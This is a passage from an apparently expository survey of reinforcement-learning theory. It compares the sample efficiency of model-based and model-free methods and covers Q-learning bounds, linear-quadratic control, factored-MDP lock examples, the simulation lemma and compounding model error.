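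Chen and colleagues avoid the problem one state at a time. They remove the state's data from the model and replace the state with a dead end that has a fixed reward. The values in this altered model are independent of the removed draws, so the polling argument applies to them. If the reward is right, they also equal the values in the original model. The right reward depends on the removed data, but it is a single number, so it is enough to check a fine grid of N + 1 possible rewards. This adds only a logarithmic factor to the sample count.

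Researchers could not at first prove that a poor model was enough. The guarantee from Azar and colleagues held only from S²A/(1 − γ)² samples, or 10¹⁵ in the example, more than the number of entries in the table. In *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) lowered this minimum to SA/(1 − γ), or ten draws per pair. With fewer samples, no method can guarantee a policy better than a random guess. Li and colleagues added small random changes to the rewards before planning, but Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that this step is unnecessary.

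A model-based learner can also reuse its model when the designer changes the reward, planning again without collecting more samples. If a set of reward functions is fixed in advance, the number of samples needed to plan well for all of them grows only logarithmically with the number of functions.

### Why plain Q-learning needs more

In each round, Q-learning with a generative model draws one next state for every state-action pair, moves each Q-value a fraction α of the way towards its new target, and discards the draws. Chen and colleagues prove that this takes about SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. In the example, that is 10¹¹ samples, ten times as many as the plug-in method needs.

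This upper bound alone would not prove that Q-learning is worse, because the proof might be loose. In 1999 Kearns and Singh gave a bound that grows with the seventh power of the horizon for a variant of Q-learning, which would mean 10¹⁴ samples here. But Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound by constructing a task with four states and two actions. Under two common choices of step size, plain Q-learning needs a number of samples that grows with the fourth power of the horizon to make its mean-square error small on this task.

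The extra factor comes from a combination of forgetting and optimism. Q-learning computes its early targets from bad values, so the influence of those targets has to fade. With a step size of α, each round removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the initial error, so over T rounds α must be at least about 1/((1 − γ)T). The current estimate is roughly an average over the last 1/α draws. When γ is 0.9, a learner that has made 10,000 draws for each state-action pair therefore relies on only the last 1,000 or so.

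Forgetting alone does not worsen the rate. If each state has only one action, the learner only has to estimate the value of a fixed policy, and Chen and colleagues prove that it matches the plug-in method's rate. Its targets are too high about as often as they are too low, so most of the errors cancel.

With more than one action, the target contains the maximum of several noisy estimates, which is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 5 and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate averages 5.56. Because this bias is always upward, it adds up over the horizon.

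A rough calculation gives the right size. The next state's value has a variance of about 10, so an average over 1,000 draws has a typical error of √(10/1,000) = 0.1. Taking the maximum raises the target by a similar amount at every step, which adds up to 1 over ten steps, the entire error tolerance. The plug-in planner also takes a maximum over noisy estimates, but in every sweep it applies its latest values to all the draws it has made, so with 1,000 draws per pair it reaches the same precision as Q-learning does with 10,000.

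So the advantage here comes from reusing samples, not from predicting steps the learner has never taken. If a Q-learner kept every draw in a replay buffer and replayed them with shrinking step sizes until its values settled, it would end up with the same Q-function as the plug-in planner. This is because drawing at random from an action's stored outcomes is the same as sampling from the model's estimated probabilities. However, that learner would not count as model-free under the theorists' memory test.

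### Variance reduction

A Q-learner can also recover the lost factor without storing its samples. It freezes a fairly good value function V₀ as a reference and splits the average it needs into two parts:

E[V(s′)] = E[V₀(s′)] + E[V(s′) − V₀(s′)]

Because V₀ is fixed, the learner can estimate its average accurately from one large batch and store one number per state-action pair. After that, it needs fresh draws only to estimate the average of the difference, V − V₀. If V stays within 0.5 of V₀ everywhere, the difference has a variance of at most 0.25 instead of about 10, so the learner needs only about a fortieth as many draws for the same precision. Once its values have improved, it adopts them as the new reference and repeats the process. Variance-reduced policy gradients use a similar method.

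Li and colleagues review two methods of this kind. Sidford and colleagues' variance-reduced Q-value iteration finds an ε-optimal policy with SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, which brings the example back to 10¹⁰. Wainwright's variance-reduced Q-learning achieves the same rate for estimating the Q-function, but an accurate Q-function does not guarantee an equally good policy.

Both guarantees require ε to be at most 1, which matters when samples are scarce and a rough policy is enough. For ε = 3, the plug-in method needs about 10⁹ samples in the example, while the variance-reduced guarantees still require at least 10¹⁰.

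### Learning online and from a fixed log

For an online learner, which also has to explore, theorists often count the steps on which its current policy is more than ε worse than the best. The lower bound on this count is again SA/((1 − γ)³ε²).

For a while, a model-free method had the best guarantees in this setting. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus to actions it has tried only a few times. Their bound grows with the horizon to the power 5.5, which gives about 3 × 10¹² for the example. The best earlier bound at that accuracy, for a model-based method, grows with the sixth power, which gives 10¹³. They also matched the lower bound by adding a reference value function like V₀, but only when ε is extremely small, and ε must be even smaller as the numbers of states and actions grow. Chen and colleagues report that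 model-based methods now achieve the optimal rate online, offline and with a generative model, even when samples are very scarce.

In offline learning, the plug-in method fills its table from a fixed log, where some state-action pairs can appear far more often than others. If the best policy depends on a pair that occurs once in every billion steps, the log must contain 10¹² steps to supply 1,000 samples of it. Offline learners therefore often lower the estimated value of pairs with few samples, so that the planner does not choose a policy just because a few lucky samples made it look good.

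### The memory cost and an open question

At four bytes per number, the full transition table in the example would fill 40 terabytes, while the table of Q-values takes 40 megabytes. The plug-in method needs much less space than the full table because it has to store only the transitions it has seen. That is still up to 10¹⁰ entries, or about 40 gigabytes, and reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 would multiply the number of samples by 100. Planning takes about 90 sweeps through this data, which Q-learning doesn't need to store.

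In November 2026 Chen and colleagues listed as an open question whether a model-free method can be optimal at every level of accuracy and still keep this memory advantage. Plain Q-learning cannot do both. The variance-reduced methods keep the advantage, but their guarantees do not cover large errors. For the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy with a generative model, plain temporal-difference learning (the one-action case of Q-learning) does both.

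### How quickly tables grow

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Suppose the agent in the million-state task must also track whether each of ten doors is open. This multiplies S by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and raises the number of samples the plug-in method needs from 10¹⁰ to about 10¹³. Ten more doors raise it to about 10¹⁶.

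Bodies with many joints need even more samples, because each added joint multiplies the number of actions as well as the number of states. On the coarse grid described earlier, Half-Cheetah has a trillion states and 729 actions. At 1,000 draws per state-action pair, the plug-in method would need about 7 × 10¹⁷ samples. A simulator running at 10,000 steps per second would take about 2.3 million years to generate them. If the states were camera images, the method would need far more samples still.

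Such tasks may still be feasible despite these figures. The lower bound applies to problems where sampling one state-action pair gives no information about the others. In a running robot, however, a knee bent at 30 degrees responds to torque almost exactly as it does at 31. A tabular method cannot use this similarity because it estimates each row of the table separately.

For the same reason, Q-learning's extra factor of the horizon may not carry over to images or bodies with many joints. That factor comes from comparing two ways of filling in a table. Belomestny and colleagues note that learners in large or continuous spaces have to use function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters. The number of samples then depends on how well the formula can capture the transitions or the values, and one of these may be much simpler than the other.

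## Theory: when a model saves samples in large or continuous problems

In a large problem, whether a model saves samples depends on what the learner assumes about states it has not visited. Belomestny and colleagues say researchers believe that model-free methods need more samples. Theorists have proved this for some kinds of structure, but for others they have proved that model-based and model-free methods do equally well.

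### What the learner assumes

A learner that uses function approximation searches a class of functions, such as all those a given neural network can compute. A model-based learner searches a class of models, and a Q-learner searches a class of Q-functions. The class is *realizable* if it contains the true model or, for a Q-learner, the Q-function of the best policy. Most guarantees assume that the class is at least approximately realizable, and the number of samples they require grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. Other things being equal, a class of a million functions requires only twice as many samples as a class of a thousand.

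Assuming that a class of models contains the true model is stronger than assuming that a class of Q-functions contains the true Q-function. If the true model is in the class, a learner can plan in each model and collect the resulting Q-functions. This collection contains the true Q-function and is no larger than the class of models. However, a class containing the true Q-function does not similarly provide a class containing the true model. For example, if the corridor robot's camera can also see a television, a realizable class of models must include one that predicts the programmes, but the Q-function need not depend on them.

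According to *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), model-based methods rely on stronger function approximation than model-free methods but can need exponentially fewer samples.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Linear-quadratic control is the simplest continuous problem in which theorists have measured the difference. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the action u is a list of d numbers, such as motor torques. The next state is

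x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where A and B are unknown matrices and w is random noise. Each step has a cost that is quadratic in x and u, and the agent tries to keep the total cost low.

Tu and Recht's *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019) begins with the easier task of evaluating a fixed controller u = Kx, under which the state follows x′ = Lx + w, with L = A + BK. The plug-in method estimates L by least squares and calculates the value function from it. The model-free alternative, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), fits the value function directly to satisfy the Bellman equation as closely as possible across the samples.

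A model helps because each step gives more equations for the dynamics than for the value function. If the state has n = 20 dimensions, L has 400 entries. Each step reveals all 20 numbers of the next state, so without noise 20 steps are enough to find L. The value function is quadratic with 210 coefficients, and each step gives only one equation for them, so LSTD needs 210 steps. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute most of the gap between model-based and model-free methods in linear-quadratic control to this difference in information per step.

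With noise, both methods need more data, but Tu and Recht proved that the plug-in method always has the lower error given enough data. On one family of systems, the plug-in method's mean-square error after T steps is proportional to n²/T, while LSTD's is at least proportional to n³/T. This advantage comes from using the fact that the state moves linearly. It doesn't come from reusing data, as it did in tabular problems, because both methods use every sample they have collected.

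The plug-in method is also given the cost formula in advance. If it had to learn the formula from observed costs, it would need 210 steps for that too, and its advantage in the noiseless count would disappear. But when the movements are noisy and the costs are exact, it needs those steps only once, and the advantage returns as data accumulates.

Tu and Recht then compared ways of finding a good controller on systems where the cost is the squared length of the state and the best action cancels everything carried over from the previous state. The plug-in learner takes random actions for N episodes of T steps, fits A and B, and computes the best controller for the fitted system. The policy-gradient learner runs REINFORCE with one of three baselines. The table gives the excess cost of the final controller, leaving out constants. The policy-gradient entries are lower bounds.

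| Method | Excess cost | Episodes needed, relative to plug-in, for n = 20, d = 10, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantages | d²n/N | 10 |
| Policy gradient, exact value baseline | Tdn²/N | 2,000 |
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | T²dn³/N | 4,000,000 |

The plug-in figure does not depend on T because longer episodes supply more data but also have more steps over which the controller's errors add to the cost. No method can improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor on these systems, at least when d is no more than n/2.

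Even with exact advantages, policy gradient is worse than the model-based method by a factor of d. This resembles the earlier example with 50 action dimensions, where each sample measured the slope along only one random direction. The comparison favors policy gradient, since calculating exact advantages or values requires knowing A and B. A real learner would have to estimate the advantages or values from the same data.

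However, the result is asymptotic in N and applies to REINFORCE with a particular schedule of step sizes, on systems chosen so that policy gradient converges. It does not cover off-policy actor-critic methods, which reuse their samples. The true dynamics are also linear, so more data can remove any error in the model.

### When linear features give the same answer

In 2008 Parr and colleagues proved that, for evaluating a policy with fixed linear features, learning a model makes no difference at all. Suppose each state has a short list of features, and the learner approximates its value by a weighted sum of them, with weights w. Put the features of the sampled states in a matrix Φ, one row per sample, the features of the next states in Φ′, and the rewards in a list r. LSTD chooses w so that

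Φᵀ(r + γΦ′w − Φw) = 0

which means that the remaining errors in the Bellman equation are uncorrelated with the features.

A model-based learner can instead use least squares to predict the reward and the next state's features from the current features. Its predictions have coefficients

q = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr and F = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΦ′

The value weights in this model satisfy w = q + γFw. Multiplying both sides by ΦᵀΦ gives ΦᵀΦw = Φᵀr + γΦᵀΦ′w, which is the LSTD equation. So the two learners get the same weights from the same data, even if the features are poor.

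This is consistent with Tu and Recht's finding that a model beats LSTD, because their two methods use different features. For n = 20, LSTD's features are the 210 squares and products of the state's 20 numbers. The model equivalent to LSTD would predict each of these features from all 210, which takes 44,100 coefficients. Tu and Recht's model predicts the 20 original numbers with 400 coefficients and works out from them how the squares and products must change. A learner that fitted the larger model would also be model-based, but it would have no advantage over LSTD.

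Model-free methods can also be as sample-efficient as any other method when the transitions are linear in known features. In such a *linear MDP*, the next-state probabilities for every state-action pair are a blend of K unknown distributions in known proportions. In 2019 Yang and Wang introduced a variance-reduced form of Q-learning that needs about K/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples from a generative model, provided that K of the pairs can represent all the others. They also proved that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this comes to about 10⁵ samples regardless of the number of states, compared with 10¹⁰ for the table with a million states and ten actions.

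In both results, the learner has the features from the start. A neural network has to learn its features, and it may learn better ones by predicting the next state than by fitting values. MR.Q, a recent model-free algorithm, uses prediction only to learn features.

### A lock with many digits

To show that model-free methods as a class need more samples, theorists first have to define the class. The memory test that Chen and colleagues apply to tabular problems doesn't work well for linear-quadratic control, because a Q-function can take more memory than the model. With n = 20 state dimensions and d = 10 control dimensions, the model's matrices A and B have 600 entries, while a quadratic Q-function stored as a full matrix has 900.

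Sun and colleagues instead define a method as model-free, relative to a class of functions G, if it uses a state x only through the values g(x, a) that the functions in G assign to it. Such a method cannot distinguish two states that have the same values under every function in G. For the comparison, they give the model-based learner a class of models, and the model-free learner the optimal Q-functions and policies for those models.

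Their example is a factored MDP, a task whose state consists of many variables, each depending on only a few variables at the previous step. For the ten doors described earlier, a full transition table has about a million entries per action. If the doors open and close independently, ten separate tables, one per door, have 40 entries in total.

In Sun and colleagues' task, the agent must enter a secret code of, say, 20 digits, each −1 or +1. The state has one variable per digit, and each action writes the next digit. After the last digit, the environment checks the code, leaving correct digits unchanged and replacing wrong ones with 2. The reward is 1 if no 2 appears and 0 otherwise. The learner knows all of this except the code.

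A learner that sees the state needs one episode to find the code. It enters any code, looks at which digits turned into 2, and changes those. A model-free learner in Sun and colleagues' sense sees only Q-values. At the final state, every Q-function in its class equals the reward, so every wrong code produces the same list of zeros, whether one digit was wrong or all 20. The learner has to try codes until one works, which takes about half a million episodes on average and twice as many for each extra digit.

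The result depends heavily on the class G. Sun and colleagues show that the gap disappears if G also includes Q-functions for some other rewards, such as a reward for the third digit not being 2. These functions reveal each digit. Adding them makes G only 61 times larger, which raises the base-2 logarithm of its size from about 20 to about 26. Dong and colleagues object that the definition does not describe deep reinforcement learning well, because its networks normally have far more capacity than the problem requires. They also point out that the sparse reward is a crucial reason for the failure.

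An ordinary deep Q-learner would probably still struggle with this lock, though both objections are fair. It sees the digits, but it learns from a next state only through the reward and the value it assigns to that state. Until it happens upon the code, every reward is zero, so its values would settle towards zero everywhere and it would learn nothing from the 2s about which digits to change.

### How many experiments expose a wrong model

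Sun and colleagues also give a model-based algorithm for more general tasks. It keeps a list of candidate models and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick the remaining model that promises the highest return, and run its best policy.
2. If the actual return is close to the promise, stop. The true model is still on the list and promises no more than this, so the policy is nearly optimal.
3. Otherwise, find a time step at which the model was wrong, collect more data there, and remove every model that predicts this data badly.

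The number of rounds depends on the *witness rank*, which is roughly the number of linearly independent rows in a table of prediction errors. The table has a row for each model whose policy might collect the data and a column for each model being tested. Each entry measures how badly the tested model predicts that data. If the witness rank is 3, three well-chosen datasets can be used to rule out every wrong model, even if there are billions.

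An earlier model-free algorithm, OLIVE, works similarly but checks only whether predicted values are consistent with the rewards. The Bellman rank, OLIVE's counterpart to the witness rank, is never smaller and can be exponentially larger. In the lock, a learner that checks values rules out only one code with each wrong guess, while a learner that checks the predicted digits rules out all the wrong codes at once.

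For factored MDPs, Sun and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm needs about d²L³HK²/ε² episodes, where d is now the number of variables, H the episode length, K the number of actions and L the number of parameters in the model. This bound is polynomial, but for the 20-digit lock it is about 10¹⁷ episodes even with ε = 1, while there are only about a million codes to try. It drops below the number of codes only when the lock has more than about 70 digits. The bound is very loose, since one episode is enough. The algorithm may also be impractical to run, because nobody has shown how to carry out its first step efficiently for a large class of models.

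A realizable class of models is not enough by itself, either. Suppose the lock showed no digits at the end, and the right code only raised the chance of a reward from 50% to 60%. Sun and colleagues prove that even a learner that knew everything about the lock except the code would need a number of episodes exponential in the length of the code. The model saves samples in the original lock because the next state contains useful information that the reward does not.

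### Simple rules with complicated values

Another argument for models is that the rules of an environment can be much simpler than the best way to act in it. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.0110… in binary. Each step doubles the number and drops the whole part, which moves every digit one place to the left. The reward is 1 when the first digit after the point is 1.

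The first of the two actions does nothing more, while the second also adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the effective horizon, and reduces the reward slightly. If the digit in place H is 0, adding 2⁻ᴴ turns it into a 1, which will earn a reward when it reaches the front. The best policy therefore takes the second action only when digit H + 1 of the current state, which is about to move into place H, is 0.

For each action, the graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces. The best policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, because digit H + 1 alternates between 0 and 1 that many times. That is 2,048 pieces for γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. The value function is a fractal. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise-linear policy earning at least 92% of the best return needs exponentially many pieces, so a network of fixed depth would have to be exponentially wide.

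This helps only model-based learners that plan when they act. Planning k steps ahead before using a learned Q-function can give a policy 2ᵏ times as many pieces as the Q-function has. A Dyna-style learner that trains a policy network on imagined steps still has to fit the same complicated policy. Dong and colleagues found that such methods also fell short on these tasks, even with plenty of samples.

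Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) give a simpler example in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a row of switches, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all are off. Predicting the next state is trivial. But the agent can reach the reward only if an even number of switches are on, so the value function depends on whether that number is odd or even. Logic circuits of fixed depth need exponential size to compute this. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar gap for a broader family of tasks.

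These gaps matter less for neural networks, which can easily add up their inputs. A network with one hidden layer and about as many units as there are switches can count the switches and compute the value from the count. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) makes the same objection to Zhu and colleagues' broader family and constructs a harder task.

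In Feng and Zhong's task, the state contains a logical formula, and the agent sets the formula's variables to true or false one at a time. It earns 1 if the finished assignment satisfies the formula, or it can give up at the start for 0.5. A small network can represent the rules, since they only involve recording each choice and checking the result. But to choose the first action, the agent must know whether any assignment satisfies the formula. This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems for which no efficient method is known. Under a widely believed conjecture, no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can represent the best policy or its value function.

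That task remains hard even with a perfect model, because the planner must solve 3-SAT. A model reduces what the agent has to learn from experience, but planning with it may be computationally infeasible.

Feng and Zhong also describe a task in which the policy is easier to represent than the value function. The agent evaluates a logic circuit one gate at a time and earns a reward if the output is 1. Choosing a gate whose inputs are ready is easy, but knowing the value in advance requires knowing the circuit's output. They suggest that the model is typically the simplest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function.

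### From simple functions to fewer samples

If the true model is simple, a learner can search a smaller class of models, which lowers the standard upper bounds on the number of samples it needs. Feng and Zhong offer this as a reason that model-based methods tend to need fewer samples, as do Zhu and colleagues. The argument is suggestive, but a smaller upper bound for model-based methods does not prove that model-free methods need more samples. In practice, developers also use networks far larger than the simplest one that would fit, and a simple model can still take many samples to learn if the informative states are hard to reach.

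The model can also be more complex than the policy and value function. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict and have no effect on the reward. Feng and Zhong suggest that such cases may be atypical or pathological, but they are quite ordinary for a robot with a camera, since leaves moving outside a window are harder to predict than the value of reaching a charger.

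Experiments on simulated bodies do fit the proposed order. Feng and Zhong trained agents on four tasks, including Half-Cheetah and a humanoid, then fitted networks of several sizes to data from those agents. In every case the Q-function was the hardest to fit, the policy was next, and the transitions and rewards were the easiest. Zhu and colleagues also found the Q-function harder to fit than the transitions or rewards on five tasks.

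These comparisons may overstate the model's advantage. The researchers measured its error relative to the size or spread of the next state. A body moves little in one simulated step, so a network that copied the current state might score fairly well. The "optimal" Q-functions were approximations taken from trained agents, so they may have been more irregular than the true ones. The tests also used joint readings rather than images and covered only states that a trained agent visits.

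### When good features are not enough

A task may take a very large number of samples to learn even when a simple function describes it well. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove that a learner can need a number of episodes exponential in the episode length H, even when the Q-functions of all policies are linear in d known features up to an error of about √(H/d).

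A maze illustrates the difficulty. The agent turns left or right 20 times and ends up in one of about a million rooms, only one of which contains a reward of 1. Each room has a random list of 2,000 features, scaled to length 1. With so many features, any two lists are nearly perpendicular, and the closest pair has a dot product of about 0.16. If the agent used the rewarded room's features as its weights, it would predict a reward of 1 for that room and between about -0.16 and 0.16 for every other room.

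So a linear function fits all million rooms fairly well. But the agent learns almost nothing about the other rooms by visiting an empty one, because a small error there is consistent with nearly any other room being the winner. It has to search about half a million rooms on average. If the function fitted exactly and nothing were random, each visit would give an exact equation for the 2,000 weights, and 2,000 well-chosen visits would be enough to find them. But Weisz and colleagues have since proved that, in general, even an exactly linear optimal Q-function can require exponentially many samples.

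A perfect model of the maze's corridors would not help, because the agent lacks only the location of the reward. So Du and colleagues' bound holds even when the learner knows every transition. They prove a similar bound for tasks whose transitions and rewards are approximately linear, so a model-based learner with good but imperfect features can fail in the same way.

A simple policy can be just as hard to find. Du and colleagues construct tasks in which the best policy is exactly linear, with a clear margin between right and wrong actions, yet the learner still needs exponentially many episodes. If an expert demonstrated the right actions, the learner could learn the same policy from a manageable number of examples.

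Without an expert, the learner lacks information about which states its functions should fit. Policy-gradient methods have much better guarantees when the episodes' starting states cover those the best policy would visit. In the maze, this would mean starting some episodes a few turns from the winning room. To arrange this deliberately, a designer must know roughly where the reward is.

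## Theory: how errors in a model lead to worse policies

A learner usually has to plan before its model is accurate. How much this worsens the policy depends on how large the model's errors are, which states they affect, and how widely the planner searches.

### The simulation lemma

The basic result, the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002), bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its true value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner knows them, so only the transitions can be wrong. The model's error for a state and action is the total variation distance between its distribution over next states and the true one, which is the share of probability the model puts on the wrong next states. If the corridor robot's true probability of moving right from cell 3 is 0.9 and the model's estimate is 0.89, the error is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such error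 over all states and actions.

Take any policy, with true value V and value V̂ in the model. Both satisfy the Bellman equation, with true transitions P and model transitions P̂. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting γE_P[V̂(s′)], gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ E_P[V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ (E_P[V̂(s′)] − E_P̂[V̂(s′)])

Let Δ be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The first term is then at most γΔ. The second compares two averages of the same function, which differ only because the model has moved a share ε of the probability to other states. No two values differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γε/(1 − γ). Hence Δ ≤ γΔ + γε/(1 − γ), and

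Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

If the learner also has to estimate the rewards and is wrong by up to ε_R, this adds at most ε_R/(1 − γ).

A planner chooses the policy with the highest estimated value in the model. If each estimate can be off by up to Δ, the model's value may be Δ too low for the best policy and Δ too high for the chosen one, so the chosen policy can be up to 2Δ worse than the best one.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the value error is at most 0.9 and the planner loses at most 1.8, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, these bounds rise to 99 and 198. The maximum return is then 100, so the bound of 198 on the planner's loss is uninformative.

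### A tight version

The proof is loose because it lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step without limit. After 200 steps, it would have misplaced 200%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ remains after t steps. With a 1% error, half is left after 69 steps. Only the rest can affect the value, which gives

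Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This is 0.83 for γ = 0.9 and 49.7 for γ = 0.99. Doubling the second figure gives 99.5, so even this version hardly limits the planner's loss over long horizons.

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound on the value error is possible. Their example is essentially the machine from the tabular theory, which earns 1 per step until it breaks down. If the machine never breaks down but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, its value at γ = 0.99 is 100 in reality and 50.3 in the model.

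This can lead a planner to choose the worse of two machines. Suppose machine A never breaks down and machine B breaks down 2% of the time, but the model estimates a breakdown rate of about 1% for both, with B very slightly more reliable. Each estimate is off by about one percentage point. The planner chooses B, which is worth 33.6, and loses two thirds of the return A would have given. At γ = 0.9, the same mistake reduces the return only from 10 to 8.5.

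*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that because the bound is tight, improvements must come from training the model for a different objective. But the bound is tight only in the worst case, when every error shifts the value in the same direction. In the million-state example, nearly every row of the model had close to the maximum total variation error, and the plan was still good because the errors averaged out.

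### Compounding error

When a learner chains predictions into a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose the state is a position, the model's one-step error is at most δ, and the model magnifies a difference between two inputs by at most a factor L. This factor is the model's Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that it plays a central part in multi-step error. After n steps, the error is at most

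δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With a one-step error of 1 mm and a rollout of 50 steps, the total error stays below 10 mm if L = 0.9, because earlier errors shrink. It can reach 50 mm if L = 1, and 1.16 metres if L = 1.1.

The one-step error may itself grow during a rollout, because the model has to predict from states unlike any in its training data. Models of raw images can produce scenes that the real system never could, such as a game screen with half a ball, and such scenes have no correct next step for the model to learn.

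One remedy is to limit L when training the model, though this can make it less accurate where small differences matter, as when a foot just touches or just misses the ground. Another is to use a multi-step model, which takes a sequence of actions and predicts all the resulting states at once. This avoids feeding its predictions back into the model, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour over many steps can be much more complex than over one, so these predictions may be less accurate.

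### Are model-free methods any better?

In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) argues that the theory does not support the common view that compounding error is a particular weakness of models. The simulation lemma's bound, as a share of the maximum return, grows linearly with the effective horizon, and almost every method that learns from single steps, including most Q-learning methods, does no better. A Q-learner also builds on its own estimates, so an error in the value of cell 4 passes into the value of cell 3 and then cell 2. For finding a good policy, the bounds for popular model-free methods often grow with the square of the horizon, while the model-based bound still grows linearly.

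Jiang suggests that models do badly in practice because the usual training methods don't control the one-step error that the lemma assumes is small. Developers often train a network to make a single prediction of the next state and penalise its squared distance from the real one. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the model predicts that a robot's hand will end up 1 mm from its true position. Any difference between the predicted and true states makes the total variation error 1, the maximum possible, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee.

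A small distance between predicted and actual states can also hide a serious mistake. If a ball bounces left or right with equal probability, the prediction with the lowest squared error is halfway between the two outcomes, where the ball never goes. A planner using this prediction might place the paddle in the middle and always miss.

Maximum-likelihood training controls the right error in principle. The model outputs probabilities, and the learner makes the observed next states as probable as possible. This reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a total variation error of at most 0.01. The method requires enough data and a class of models that contains the true one. It is also hard to apply to images, because every possible image is a separate outcome.

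### When a near miss is good enough

Training a model to minimize the distance between predicted and actual next states makes sense if nearby states have similar values. If moving the state by one unit changes its value in the model by at most 5, then a prediction that is off by 0.01 changes the estimated value by at most 0.05. Jiang points out that linear-quadratic control has this property because its value functions are smooth. In that setting, minimizing squared error is also equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation if the noise is normally distributed.

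*On Training in Imagination* gives a bound for deterministic environments that are smooth in this sense. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. If the model's predicted next state is never more than ε_dyn from the true one, and its predicted reward is never off by more than ε_rew, the difference between a policy's true return and its return in the model is at most

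ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The policy's constant L_π appears because an error in the state also changes the action. If a robot's estimated position is 1 cm too far left, it steers differently, which can make the error in the next state larger. Each step therefore multiplies an existing error by up to L_f(1 + L_π), while discounting multiplies its effect by γ. Adding up these effects over all later steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)).

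This factor is very sensitive to the policy. With γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1, it is 18 when L_π = 0.05 and 100 when L_π = 0.1. It grows without limit as L_π approaches 0.111, and beyond that the bound no longer applies. *On Training in Imagination* describes what happens there as an open question. Even a policy with L_π = 0.1 responds weakly, changing the action by at most a tenth of a unit when the state changes by one unit. A robot that has to keep its balance must react far more strongly.

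The bound also ignores how feedback can shrink errors. Suppose the next position is x + u and the policy sets u = −0.5x, so the robot moves halfway back to zero at each step. An error in x then halves at each step. But L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so the formula allows for errors that grow by half at each step, and the bound does not apply at γ = 0.9. In the paper's 525 simulated cases, the bound always held, but in the median case it was about 65 times too large.

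### Distribution shift

These bounds all use the model's largest error anywhere, whereas training controls only its average error on the data. Suppose 1% of the robot's samples come from cell 4, and the model is completely wrong there and right everywhere else. Its average error on the data is 0.01, but its average error under a policy that spends half its time in cell 4 is 0.5.

This problem is called distribution shift, and planning tends to cause it, because the purpose of planning is to find a policy that behaves differently from the one that gathered the data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, include it in their bound. Let ε_m be the model's average error on the data policy's states, at the worst time step, and let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state. With rewards of at most 1,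 the new policy's true return is at least its return in the model minus

2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4ε_π/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, ε_m = 0.01 and ε_π = 0.05, the bound comes to 21.8, more than twice the maximum return. Even a perfect model would lower it only to 20, because the bound makes no assumption about how well the model generalises to new states. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) objects that this kind of bound keeps a learner close to its old policy, even though a learner with an almost perfect model should be free to search all policies.

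### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues reduce both compounding error and distribution shift with branched rollouts. The learner picks a real state from its replay buffer, follows its current policy in the model for k steps, trains on the result, and repeats from another real state. It can therefore train on the end of a long task without predicting everything that leads up to it. Dyna's one-step rollouts are the case k = 1.

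Suppose for now that we know e, the model's error on the states the *new* policy visits. The bound on the difference in return then simplifies to

2[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + ke/(1 − γ)]

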